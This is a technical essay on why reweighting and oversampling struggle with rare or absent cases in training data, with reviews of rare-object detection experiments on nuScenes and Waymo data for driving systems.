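### Where the identity fails

The derivation divides by $p$, so it needs $p > 0$ wherever $q > 0$. In other words, the support of the training distribution has to cover everything the vehicle will meet. If it doesn't, the loss on the road has two parts:

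$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \int_{p>0} \ell\, q \;+\; \int_{p=0} \ell\, q.$$

The weighted training loss includes only the loss from cases the training distribution can produce. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that when other cases occur in deployment, the weighted loss understates the true loss for every possible classifier. Suppose double strollers make up one encounter in 100,000, the training distribution cannot produce them, and the network has a loss of 10 on them. The understatement is only 0.0001, too small to notice in an average, but it is the entire contribution of double strollers to the true loss. No weighting factor can recover it, because the training data has no double strollers to weight.

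A case can also be possible under $p$ and still be missing by chance. If it occurs in one frame in ten million, a dataset of a million independent frames has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The identity still holds on average over all the datasets the fleet might have recorded, because the case gets a very large weight in the datasets that contain it, but this does not help a developer whose dataset has no example.

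Fang and colleagues illustrated how importance weighting can fail when the training data miss part of the test distribution. They used points in a grid of four squares, training on only the left two and testing on all four. Importance weighting did well in one version of the task, where the boundary learned on the left also suited the right, but failed completely in another. Their solution takes a small labelled sample from the test distribution, identifies the examples that lie outside the training support, and adds them to the training set. It therefore still requires labelled examples of the missing cases.

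### Why weights can fade

Even for cases that the data do contain, weights may have less effect than the identity implies. The classical reasoning assumes a model too simple to fit every training example, so it must make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. An overparameterised network can fit every example, and if every loss is zero, the weighted sum is zero for any weights.

A simple example is a model with three adjustable numbers, which separately determine its answers on cars, strollers and double strollers. With squared loss, each training step reduces the error on strollers by a fraction equal to the step size times the strollers' weight. With a step size of 0.1, 90 per cent of the error remains after 100 steps if the weight is 0.01, and less than 1 per cent remains if it is 0.5. After 10,000 steps, almost no error remains in either case, so the weight affects how quickly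 the model learns strollers but not what it learns. The number for double strollers stays at its starting value under any weights because the training data contain no examples of them.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weighting also fades in real networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs for 1,000 epochs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early on, networks with a high weight on dogs labelled more test images as dogs. By the end, the predictions were no longer clearly related to the weights. For each of the 17 weightings, they took the majority vote of nine training runs, and on an average test image 82 per cent of these votes agreed. Individual runs that differed only in their random starting values agreed 78 per cent of the time. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect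 of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, saw the effect fade in a small replication.

The logarithmic loss that most classifiers use never quite reaches zero, so the explanation is slightly different from the one for squared loss. Let $m$ be the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds that of the other class. For large margins the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

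$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore acts like a reduction of 5.5 in the margin, which is large when margins are around 10 but small once they have grown to 100. As training continues, the boundary between the classes approaches the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. That limiting boundary depends only on where the examples lie, so repeating an example does not move it. In theory, the effect of plain oversampling therefore fades as well. Pasting objects into new scenes can move the limiting boundary because it adds examples at new points.

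Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a straight boundary can separate the training data, weighting the examples changes how fast a linear classifier's boundary approaches its final position, but not the position itself. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training. Their proof covers linear models and extremely wide networks trained with squared loss until they fit all their data. Whatever the weights, each training step moves a linear model's parameters along a combination of the training examples, and only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every example. They also showed that regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, lets weighting change the final model only if the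 penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

How far this applies to a driving network depends on whether the network fits all its training data. Xu and colleagues found that weights have a lasting effect on data the model cannot separate. Forecasting has plenty of such data, since two drivers with nearly the same recorded movement can turn in different directions at a junction. Byrd and Lipton also found that penalising large network parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Weights also kept some effect in a network with batch normalisation, a rescaling of internal signals that many detectors use. Removing examples from one class clearly changed the predictions too, and weighting did not undo the change.

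### Stopping early and retraining the last layer

Training usually stops long before the weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle in a language model that developers normally fine-tune for three or four. For linear models, Xu and colleagues derived a bound on the distance from the final boundary that shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

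In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain what weights do early in training. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare digits by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With weights, it had improved on all four by about step 70.

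They then analysed a simplified model in which common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones. The time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it shows up in the table of training labels, and distinctions between common classes show up about $\sqrt{R}$ times as strongly as those between rare classes. Measured in units of the time needed for the first distinction, the delay between the first and the last is

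$$\Delta T = \sqrt{R} - 1.$$

With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency, the delay never exceeds $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41, however large $R$ is. At 100,000 cars per stroller, the model takes 316 times as long to learn the last distinction as to learn the first if it is trained without weights, and at most 1.41 times as long with them. If training stopped at ten times the time needed for the first distinction, only the weighted network would have learned to recognize strollers, although both networks would reach the same solution with enough training.

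This is a good reason to use weights when the training budget is limited. However, the analysis covers how fast the network fits the training examples, not how well it then recognises new strollers. It also treats the network's internal description of each example as freely adjustable, which leaves out what the examples look like.

Developers can also keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer. That layer has few adjustable numbers, so it often cannot fit all the data, and weights work again. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for two classes when the features of each follow a bell curve. If the rare class has share $\pi$, the usual weight is the class ratio $r = (1-\pi)/\pi$. With $d$ features, $n$ examples, $\delta = d/n$ and squared loss, the weight that equalises the two error rates is

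$$\rho = r + (r-1)\,\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

Suppose there are 50 features and 500 examples, of which 50 belong to the rare class. Then $\pi$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the class ratio is 9 and the best weight is 17. The rare class needs more than its proportional weight because the layer partly overfits the few rare examples. The formula fails when the number of rare examples falls to half the number of features ($\delta = 2\pi$), which is 25 here. Below that, no weight makes the two error rates equal.

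Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on photographs of faces and on images of trucks and airplanes. It generally did better than the class ratio when there were few examples. With 1,000 face images, the class ratio was no longer the best choice either. To apply the formula, they first had to estimate how many features the layer really used, and their estimate was only two or three. Strollers in a fleet's data could fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how many features matter for recognising them.

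### Changing the margins

Since a weight amounts to a shift in the margin that fades as margins grow, some researchers change the class scores directly. Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds an offset to each class's score $f_c$ during training, based on the class's share $\pi_c$ of the data:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(f_y + \tau \log \pi_y)}{\sum_c \exp(f_c + \tau \log \pi_c)}.$$

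With $\tau = 1$ and 100,000 cars per stroller, the offsets raise the car score by 11.5 relative to the stroller score during training. The network has to make up this difference to classify each stroller in the training data correctly. The developer drops the offsets in use, so strollers keep the higher scores that the network learned to give them.

A fixed offset also matters less as scores grow. The vector-scaling loss, from Kini and colleagues in 2021, adds an offset but also multiplies each class's score by a class-specific factor, which keeps its effect at any scale. Stromberg and colleagues describe this loss as a way to overcome the ineffectiveness of weighting in overparameterised models.

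Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, explain why margins matter so much for rare classes. They study linear classifiers, which also describe the last layer of a deep network. With many features, such a classifier can push every training example to the correct side of the boundary, even those it would misclassify if they were new. The two classes share a limited capacity for this. Pushing the few rare examples uses little of it, so the boundary ends up too close to the rare class. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 15 per cent of them rare, the classifier pushed more than half of the rare examples up to the edge of the margin. New rare examples get no such push, and many land on the wrong side of the boundary.

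Giving the rare class a wider margin moves the decision boundary away from it. Lyu and colleagues proved that the benefit depends on how far apart the classes are relative to the number of examples and the imbalance. If the classes are far apart, the classifier does well without a wider margin. At intermediate separations, in the limit of many features, the wider margin reduces the error on the rare class from close to 100 per cent to close to zero. If the classes are too close together, the classifier does no better than guessing, whatever the margin.

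In their linear model, changing the margins moves the decision boundary without changing its direction, so the classifier uses the same features as before. It detects more strollers but also misclassifies more shopping trolleys as strollers. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a vehicle, but the classifier learns nothing new about what strollers look like.

### Training for the worst group

Instead of choosing weights in advance, a developer can let training put the weight where the network currently does worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), introduced by Sagawa and colleagues, divides the data into $K$ groups and minimises the largest of their average losses:

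$$\min_\theta \max_{k=1,\dots,K} L_k(\theta).$$

In the procedure Zhai and colleagues describe, each group has a weight $g_k$. After every step, the program multiplies each weight by $\exp(\nu L_k)$, where $L_k$ is the group's loss and $\nu$ sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose $\nu$ is 0.1, the loss on ordinary traffic is 0.1 and the loss on strollers is 2. If these losses hold for ten steps, the weight of strollers relative to ordinary traffic grows 6.7-fold. Once the network improves on strollers, their weight grows more slowly.

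Group DRO can keep poor performance on strollers from being hidden in an average, but only if someone has defined strollers as a separate group. Zhai and colleagues' finding that the effect of reweighting fades also applies to group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that, without regularisation, group DRO's test performance eventually falls to the level of ordinary training.

More general forms of DRO guard against every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. In the version that Zhai and colleagues analyse, any situation with zero probability in the training data also has zero probability in each of those distributions, so the "worst case" is the worst re-balancing of known examples and does not include new situations.

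### How rarity slows learning: Mobileye's analysis

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that rare cases are harder to learn than their frequency suggests. Many driving situations have several right answers. One driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, but each recording shows only one choice. Training on a recording corrects the network toward the choice shown, even if the network has already learned both options. These corrections cancel out on average, but in the meantime they disturb what the network has learned about other situations.

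In their mathematical construction, 90 per cent of examples are of one common type with two equally correct labels. The rest are rare cases with one correct label each. Consider a rare case with probability $p$, and let training take $T$ steps with one example per step. The rare case appears about $pT$ times, and each appearance moves the network in the same useful direction. The common examples push it at random. Random pushes grow only with the square root of their number, and in a problem with $d$ dimensions only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each push falls in the direction that matters for the rare case. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

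$$\text{SnR} \approx \frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}.$$

To learn the case reliably, the network needs a ratio of at least about one, which requires

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}.$$

A case that is ten times rarer thus takes a hundred times as many steps. With $p = 10^{-6}$ and $d = 10^4$, the network needs about $10^8$ steps, during which the case appears 100 times. If the developer oversamples the case a hundredfold, $p$ becomes $10^{-4}$ and the network needs about $10^4$ steps, 10,000 times fewer, during which the case appears about once.

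Oversampling does less to reduce the amount of driving the fleet must record. The fleet still has to record about a million examples, enough to find one of the rare case, compared with 100 million without oversampling. One appearance is enough only because each rare case in the construction is a single fixed input. A copy is therefore as good as a new example, which is not true of real strollers.

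Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then consider a whole tail of rare cases, with the $i$-th most common having a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, known as a Zipf distribution. Training masters the more common cases first, and the remaining error $\varepsilon$ is the total probability of those it has not reached. Adding up that tail gives $\varepsilon \propto i^{1-\beta}$, so the rarest case learned so far has a probability proportional to $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$. Putting this into the requirement for $T$ gives

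$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta-1)}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon \propto T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, the exponent is 1/4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much training. With a heavier tail, $\beta = 1.25$, the exponent is 0.1, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much.

They present the exponent of 0.1 as matching the Chinchilla scaling law for language models. The match is loose, since Chinchilla's fitted exponent for data is about 0.28. The exponents below 0.1 come from an earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues.

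The construction uses a network with one hidden layer and plain gradient descent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do worse. They could also do better, because developers usually shrink the step size towards the end of training, which reduces random pushes. Detectors should suffer less from this kind of noise than networks that imitate drivers, because whether an object is a car is usually much less ambiguous than what a driver will choose to do. Mobileye, which sells driving systems, also has a commercial interest in the argument. The article criticises relying on more data for end-to-end learning and ends by pointing readers to the company's own tool. The direction of the result is plausible and supports oversampling, but I would not use its numbers to plan a dataset.

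### Scenario boosting

That tool is Meteor, an AI agent that looks for kinds of situation in which a driving network fails. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, describe its objective as scenario boosting:

$$\min_\theta \max_s L_s(\theta).$$

The maximum is over every scenario $s$ that the agent can name, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic, and $L_s$ is the network's average loss over many variations of that scenario. Like group DRO, the method focuses on the group with the highest average loss, but the agent proposes the groups during training.

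Averaging the loss within each scenario protects against bad labels. Classical boosting, which repeatedly puts more weight on examples a model gets wrong, can keep increasing the weight of a single mislabelled frame. Suppose one of a scenario's 200 variations is mislabelled and has a loss of 10, while the others each have a loss of 0.1. The scenario's average loss is only about 0.15, so the method does not prioritise it. If the network instead fails on every variation with a loss of 5, the average is 5 and the method prioritises the scenario.

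Meteor starts from a failure on the training set and forms a hypothesis about its cause. In one example, it hypothesized that the network ranked something highly as a pedestrian only when the head, torso and legs were all visible. It then searched an index of recorded driving with queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the network does significantly worse on the retrieved scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and adds the scenes to the training data. When there are too few recordings, it uses a generative model to produce more.

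This addresses a weakness of group DRO, since nobody would think to define a group for pedestrians without visible legs, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't measure how much it helps. The maximum also covers only scenarios that the agent has named, and the agent's search begins with failures on recorded examples, which a case absent from the data can't cause. The generator could produce double strollers, but only after a person or the agent had thought of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the long tail as "enumerable" with the right tools. A safety argument would need to support that claim most, and they support it only with a gallery of examples.

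### Why absent cases leave no guarantee

Together, the limits on re-balancing form an argument about guarantees. Suppose the training data contains no double strollers, and developers know only how the network performs on that data.

1. There are two possible networks, $f$ and $g$, that give the same answers on every training example. On a double stroller, $f$ reports a person with a stroller and $g$ reports nothing. A network with enough capacity to fit all its data generally has room for such differences.
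2. Because their answers are the same on every training example, $f$ and $g$ have the same loss on each one.
3. Oversampling and reweighting only change how much each of these losses counts, so the two networks also have the same total loss under any re-balancing.
4. The data therefore cannot favour $f$ over $g$. If training arrives at $f$, the reason lies elsewhere, for example in the network's design or its starting values.
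5. A guarantee for double strollers would have to be true of the network that the developers have. The training results are the same for $f$ and $g$, and $g$ fails, so those results cannot justify one.

The network may well still detect double strollers, since they resemble single ones. A guarantee about all encounters taken together is also still possible. If the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ on known cases, and absent cases make up at most a share $a$ of encounters, the overall failure rate is at most $(1-a)\varepsilon + a$, even if the network fails on every absent case. This guarantee requires a justified bound on $a$, and it does not cover any particular encounter with a double stroller.

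Two networks could also agree on every recorded hatchback and differ on a new one, but developers can estimate how often a network misses hatchbacks. They can set aside thousands of them before training and count the misses, which supports a bound on the miss rate for future hatchbacks from the same distribution. They can't do this for double strollers, because a sample set aside from the same recordings contains none.

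Rare cases lie between the two. In their paper on importance weighting, Xu and colleagues derived a bound on test error with a term proportional to $\sqrt{\int q^2/p}$ divided by the square root of the number of examples. Suppose a case makes up one example in a million in the training distribution ($p$) and one in a hundred in the target ($q$). The integral is then about 101, so the term is ten times as large as it would be without a shift, and offsetting this takes a hundred times as much data. The term grows without limit as the case becomes rarer in training. If the case is absent, the term is infinite and the bound no longer applies, because it assumes equal support.

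Augmentation can add knowledge that was not in the recordings if the developer can justify the change to the data. If a mirrored pedestrian is still a pedestrian, mirrored examples can distinguish between two networks that agree on all the original images but differ on their mirror images. If a network's design forces it to treat an image and its mirror image alike, an error bound for one also holds for the other. Training on mirrored examples encourages equal treatment but does not guarantee it. But the usual changes, such as mirroring, do not produce a double stroller from recordings without one. A developer who pastes two strollers side by side has to justify the claim that the result resembles what the sensors would record from a real double stroller.

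Pretraining is another way to widen the support. Many vision networks are trained on huge collections of web images before any driving data, and those collections probably include double strollers. The argument then applies to the combined data, from which far fewer cases are absent, so there is strong reason to expect better results on cases missing from the fleet's recordings. But a web photograph has no lidar points and usually no measured distance, so the network may learn to recognise a double stroller without learning to locate one. Developers also often do not know what the collection contains, so it is hard for them to tell which cases remain absent.

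The remaining reply is that new cases resemble old ones. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues examined this idea formally in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). They considered a learner with labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled examples from another, under three assumptions: the inputs in the two distributions are similar, some single classifier of the allowed kind does well on both, and the same input always has the same correct label. They proved that if either of the first two assumptions is dropped, the remaining two do not guarantee success. They also constructed pairs of tasks that look identical from the available data, where reweighting helps in one task and does serious harm in the other.

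The learner in these theorems receives unlabelled examples of what it will meet, an advantage that a developer facing an absent case lacks. However, the theorems cover worst-case tasks, and road scenes are not constructed to make detection fail. A double stroller has wheels, handles and a person pushing it, like the strollers in the data, and a network may well use those features. Developers can find out whether a particular network does by testing it on double strollers.

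## Experiments on detecting rare objects

Researchers test methods for detecting rare objects by training two versions of a detector that differ in one respect and scoring both on the same real recordings. Most of these comparisons use the nuScenes dataset, where oversampling has raised scores on moderately rare classes such as bicycles. On the rarest classes, such as strollers and children, most of the improvement has come from camera data and additional real examples.

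### Oversampling on the ten standard classes

Zhu and colleagues won the 2019 nuScenes detection challenge with a lidar detector trained on class-balanced samples, in which every class gets an equal quota of frames. They added the detector's components one at a time and measured mAP on the validation set, 150 scenes kept out of training. The first steps were:

| Detector | mAP, ten classes |
|---|---|
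| Base detector | 35.7 |
| + pasted objects | 37.7 |
| + class-balanced sampling | 42.6 |
| + separate output layers for groups of similar classes | 44.9 |
| + improved feature extractor | 48.6 |

Class-balanced sampling added 5.0 points, the largest gain of any single component. However, it repeats frames, which made the training set about 4.6 times as large. If all the detectors trained for the same 20 epochs, the one with balanced sampling took about 4.6 times as many training steps, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

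The ablation also reports only the mean over classes, so it does not show which classes gained. Zhu and colleagues compare their finished detector with PointPillars class by class. Bicycle AP rose from 1.6 to 22.3 and construction vehicle AP from 4.5 to 10.5. But the finished detector differs from PointPillars in nearly every component, and car AP rose too, from 70.5 to 81.1, so these figures do not isolate the effect of sampling.

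*GA-EIRFS* isolates the sampler's effect more cleanly, by comparing pairs of training runs that use the same detector, schedule, augmentation and random starting values and differ only in the sampler. Over four pairs on nuScenes, oversampling raised mAP by 0.9 points on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.6. In one of the pairs, bicycle AP rose from 30.6 to 35.9. Mean AP in that pair rose by 1.7 points for the five rarest classes and also rose, by 0.4 points, for the five most common. AP for bicycles and motorcycles rose in all four pairs, but AP for trailers rose in two and fell in two.

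The reason the method works is less clear. The sampler shows frames more often if they contain classes that are rare and that lidar observes poorly. In shorter runs of 12 epochs, a version based on frequency alone scored 53.03 and 53.61 mAP, both identical to two decimal places to the scores without re-balancing. *GA-EIRFS* concludes that the gain comes from accounting for lidar visibility. But a different sampler shows the network different frames, which should change the score at least slightly, so the identical scores suggest that the frequency-only sampler may not have been working.

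The visibility term also strengthens the oversampling. It more than doubles the sampling factor for bicycles but raises the factor for cars only from 1.29 to 1.49. A frequency rule with a larger exponent would also favour bicycles more, but the experiments do not include one that oversamples as strongly. Across the ten classes, the gain in AP correlated more with the increase in the sampling factor (0.70) than with the visibility score (0.32). This fits the simpler explanation that bicycle detection improved because bicycles were oversampled more.

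The gains did not carry over reliably to KITTI, a smaller dataset in which cyclists are the rarest class. In three pairs of runs, cyclist AP changed by +0.4, −2.7 and +1.8 points. The KITTI training data contain only 734 labelled cyclists in 514 frames, so a large repeat factor means training repeatedly on the same few frames. The results varied so much that a single pair of runs could have suggested either a clear gain or a clear loss.

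### Why oversampling raises false alarms

Peri and colleagues retrained detectors on 18 nuScenes classes to score classes such as strollers and children separately. They grouped the classes by number of annotations per class: common (more than 50,000), medium (5,000 to 50,000) and few (under 5,000). The last group consists of children, strollers, police officers, emergency vehicles, debris and personal mobility devices such as scooters.

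They found that lidar detectors produce many confident false alarms for rare classes, and they warn that class-balanced resampling adds to the problem. The reason is that a detector's confidence depends partly on how common a class was in training. Suppose that 1,000 clusters of lidar points look alike, and that 20 of them are strollers and 980 are suitcases and shopping trolleys. A well-trained detector should give each cluster a stroller confidence of 2 per cent. If the training program shows strollers $k$ times as often and leaves the other objects alone, a true share $s$ becomes

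$$s' = \frac{ks}{ks + 1 - s}.$$

With $k = 100$, the confidence rises from 2 to 67 per cent. A vehicle that acts on boxes with confidence above 50 per cent would therefore go from reporting none of the 1,000 clusters to reporting all of them, including 980 false alarms.

If oversampling raised every stroller score uniformly, AP would not change, because AP depends only on the order of the scores. The developer could also correct the shift by raising the threshold for strollers. In practice the shift is uneven. A program that pastes strollers into random scenes adds as many to highways as to shopping streets, so a suitcase on the hard shoulder may score as high as a real stroller on a pavement, and no single threshold can then separate the two.

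### Turning off re-balancing for the last epochs

One proposed remedy is to re-balance the data for most of the training and finish on the real class frequencies, so that the network's confidence can readjust. Peri and colleagues tested this with several detectors. In each case they compared 20 epochs of ordinary training with 15 such epochs followed by 5 with the measure switched off. CenterPoint, like PointPillars, uses only lidar, and TransFusion uses lidar and cameras:

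| Detector and schedule | Common | Medium | Few examples | All 18 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, on throughout | 77.1 | 45.1 | 4.3 | 40.4 |
| CenterPoint, off for last 5 epochs | 73.8 | 44.5 | 7.4 | 40.3 |
| PointPillars, on throughout | 66.4 | 30.4 | 2.9 | 31.2 |
| PointPillars, off for last 5 epochs | 54.4 | 24.2 | 1.8 | 25.1 |
| TransFusion, on throughout | 73.9 | 41.2 | 9.8 | 39.8 |
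| TransFusion, off for last 5 epochs | 73.4 | 40.9 | 8.2 | 39.0 |

CenterPoint gained 3.1 points on the classes with few examples and lost 3.3 on the common ones. PointPillars and TransFusion got worse in every group. Both schedules used re-balancing for at least 15 epochs, so the table does not compare training with and without it. If anything, CenterPoint's gain on rare classes is evidence against oversampling late in training.

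It is also unclear what Peri and colleagues switched off. They refer to class-balanced resampling when describing the method, copy-paste augmentation when discussing the results, and data augmentation in general when giving the training details. The losses on common classes give reason to suspect that more than resampling changed. Without resampling, the network trains on more cars relative to strollers, which should help it detect cars, yet PointPillars lost 12 points on the common classes. If the last five epochs also lacked flips, rotations and scaling, the networks may have overfitted to the unaltered frames.

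### Adding camera evidence

Peri and colleagues obtained larger gains without changing the training data. They ran a camera detector alongside the lidar detector and kept a lidar box only if a camera detection lay nearby. The camera detector alone had an mAP of only 20.9 over the 18 classes and 2.9 on the few-example classes, but the filter raised CenterPoint's mAP from 4.3 to 9.4 on the few-example classes and from 45.1 to 49.0 on the medium ones. CenterPoint's mAP on the common classes stayed at 77.1. PointPillars gained 10.6 points on the medium classes.

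The original CenterPoint scored 0.1 AP on strollers. Giving all classes one shared output module instead of seven separate ones raised this to 4.3, and training the network to also label each stroller as a "pedestrian" and an "object" raised it to 8.7. The camera filter then raised it to 31.6. The filter can only delete boxes, so this last gain of 22.9 points came entirely from removing false alarms.

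Many of the remaining false alarms were real people with the wrong label. Peri and colleagues recalculated AP without penalising a box labelled "child" that landed on an adult or another kind of pedestrian. Child AP rose from 5.3 to 15.2, and construction worker AP from 35.8 to 52.0. Such mistakes matter less than misses, but telling children from adults is still useful because a child is more likely to run into the road.

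In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) developed the filter into a fuller method. They project each lidar box into the camera image and match it with boxes from an ordinary image detector. If the two detectors disagree about the class, the method keeps the lidar box and takes the label from the camera. A lidar box without a match has its confidence multiplied by 0.4, and the method discards a camera box without a match. Starting from the CenterPoint that scored 4.3 on the few-example classes, they added the parts in order:

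| Added step | Common | Medium | Few examples | All 18 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, lidar only | 77.1 | 45.1 | 4.3 | 40.4 |
| Image detector | 77.1 | 55.8 | 14.4 | 47.9 |
| More labelled images | 77.1 | 57.1 | 18.6 | 49.8 |
| Comparable confidence scales | 77.8 | 58.2 | 18.7 | 50.5 |
| Probabilistic combination of scores | 77.9 | 59.4 | 20.0 | 51.4 |

The extra images were real photographs from nuImages, a related dataset labelled with 2D boxes. Adding them raised scores on the classes with few examples by 4.2 points and left scores on the common classes unchanged. New real examples are cheaper to obtain for an image detector because annotators only have to draw 2D boxes. The gains from the last two steps are less certain, because Ma and colleagues tuned their settings for each class on a validation set and report results on the nuScenes validation set. If these are the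 same set, the final 1.6 points overall may partly reflect settings fitted to the test data.

The method nearly quintupled the score on the rarest classes, but the averages do not show where it did worse. Car AP fell from 88.6 to 86.3 and truck AP from 63.4 to 60.6. The method also missed more of the heavily hidden pedestrians and vehicles that a driver most needs to anticipate. Recall on objects less than 40 per cent visible was 49.1 per cent, compared with 66.0 per cent for CenterPoint alone, probably because the image detector often misses these objects, so their lidar boxes go unmatched and lose confidence.

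The study also shows that better detection of common classes does not necessarily bring better detection of rare ones. CMT, a 2023 detector that combines lidar and cameras in one network, scored 79.9 on the common classes but only 4.8 on those with few examples. Its AP for strollers was 0.9.

### Results from 2026

Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO-3D*, used an image detector called OWL, trained on more than 10 billion pairs of web images and text. Their system turns OWL's detections into three-dimensional boxes, adds them to those from lidar, and then refines both sets using the lidar data and OWL's internal description of the image. Unlike late fusion, it can therefore detect an object that the lidar branch missed. It reached 54.6 over all 18 classes and 27.6 on the few-example classes. The AP of individual classes changed as follows:

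| Class | Original CenterPoint | Camera filter | Late fusion | FOMO-3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 82.4 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| Construction worker | 14.2 | 35.8 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| Pushable or pullable object | 21.7 | 39.3 | 58.1 | 50.0 |
| Stroller | 0.1 | 31.6 | 37.7 | 40.1 |
| Child | 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 29.8 |

The child class accounted for nearly half of FOMO-3D's gain over late fusion on the classes with few examples. Ma and colleagues suggest that children had been hard to detect because a small child near the camera looks much like a tall adult further away. FOMO-3D estimates a distance for every pixel, which may help to tell the two apart.

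To test whether OWL's training on web images mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced it with DETR, an image detector trained on nuImages, which has roughly the same class imbalance as nuScenes. The score on the few-example classes fell from 27.6 to 12.2, barely above the 10.6 of a version without cameras, while the score on the common classes stayed at about 80. DETR is also a weaker network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Most of the difference probably still comes from the rare objects in OWL's web images, because a weaker network should also have lowered the scores on common classes such as cars and adults.

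The same approach improved detection on a private dataset of highway driving, where pedestrians and cyclists are rare. At distances of up to 230 metres, AP for pedestrians rose from 58.4 with lidar alone to 68.7, and AP for cyclists rose from 74.8 to 79.3.

FOMO-3D is too slow to run in real time. Yang and colleagues recommend using it to label recordings automatically, which could supply rare examples for training a faster detector. Even the research version of the late-fusion system took 323 milliseconds per frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 4.5 metres in that time.

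*SemLT3D* (2026), which uses only cameras, also reports gains over its baselines across the 18 classes. *VERIA* (2026) reports improving rare-class detection on the nuScenes and Lyft datasets by adding generated objects.

These systems still perform much better on some classes than on others. An AP of 29.8 for children is a great improvement on 0.1, but it is far below the 90.7 that FOMO-3D scored for adults. The number of real examples seems to matter. CenterPoint scored 30.2 on the few-example classes in Argoverse 2 but 3.5 on those in nuScenes, and Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to Argoverse 2 having more examples per rare class. The datasets also differ in their classes and cities, so this comparison is only suggestive.

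### Finding and labelling new rare examples

All the benchmarks above define rarity by class. Jiang and colleagues at Waymo instead looked for unusual examples within one class, vehicles. They fully labelled 10 per cent of the Waymo training recordings, trained a detector on them, and treated the other 90 per cent as unlabelled.

The detector describes every object it finds as a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Jiang and colleagues trained a normalising flow, a network that estimates how densely such vectors are packed in any region. The flow learns a reversible mapping from a feature vector $x$ to a point $z$ in a standard bell-curve distribution. The density at $x$ then follows from

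$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{dz}{dx}\right|.$$

The first term is high when $z$ lies near the middle of the bell curve. The second term corrects for how much the mapping stretches or compresses the space around $x$. The rarity score is $-\log p(x)$, so an ordinary saloon car, whose vector is surrounded by thousands of similar ones, scores low and a flatbed trailer scores high. The objects with the highest scores included oversized trucks and a motorcycle under a trailer, but also a few boxes that annotators had drawn wrongly.

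The program sent the highest-scoring objects to human annotators, who labelled each one throughout its recording. Human labelling was limited to 1,268 tracks, about 3 per cent of those remaining. A slower, more accurate detector labelled the rest, and Jiang and colleagues then retrained the original detector on all the labelled data.

Jiang and colleagues had no labels for unusual vehicles, so they measured success using vehicles longer than 7 metres as a stand-in for rare ones. These made up 2.6 per cent of tracks chosen at random and 30.6 per cent of those chosen by the flow. Another common method, selecting objects on which several detectors disagree, yielded 13.7 per cent. That share rose to 24.6 per cent when they removed distant objects and those with few lidar points, because much of the disagreement had been about objects that were hard to see rather than unusual.

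AP on large vehicles rose from 43.6 with automatic labels alone to about 57.1 with the additional human labels, a relative gain of 31 per cent. A detector trained with human labels for all the recordings scored 60.2. When humans labelled 6 per cent of the remaining tracks instead of 3, the method matched that detector on both large and ordinary vehicles.

Unlike the gains from oversampling, this one came from vehicles whose human labels the detector had not trained on before. Jiang and colleagues did not test repeating the large vehicles in the original 10 per cent, so the study supports labelling rare examples but does not show how much better this works than re-balancing.

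They also tried choosing the tracks on which the detector made the worst errors, using the withheld labels to identify them. This improved performance little, because many of the errors were on objects that were hard to see rather than rare. Focal loss and other methods that emphasise large errors could have the same problem.

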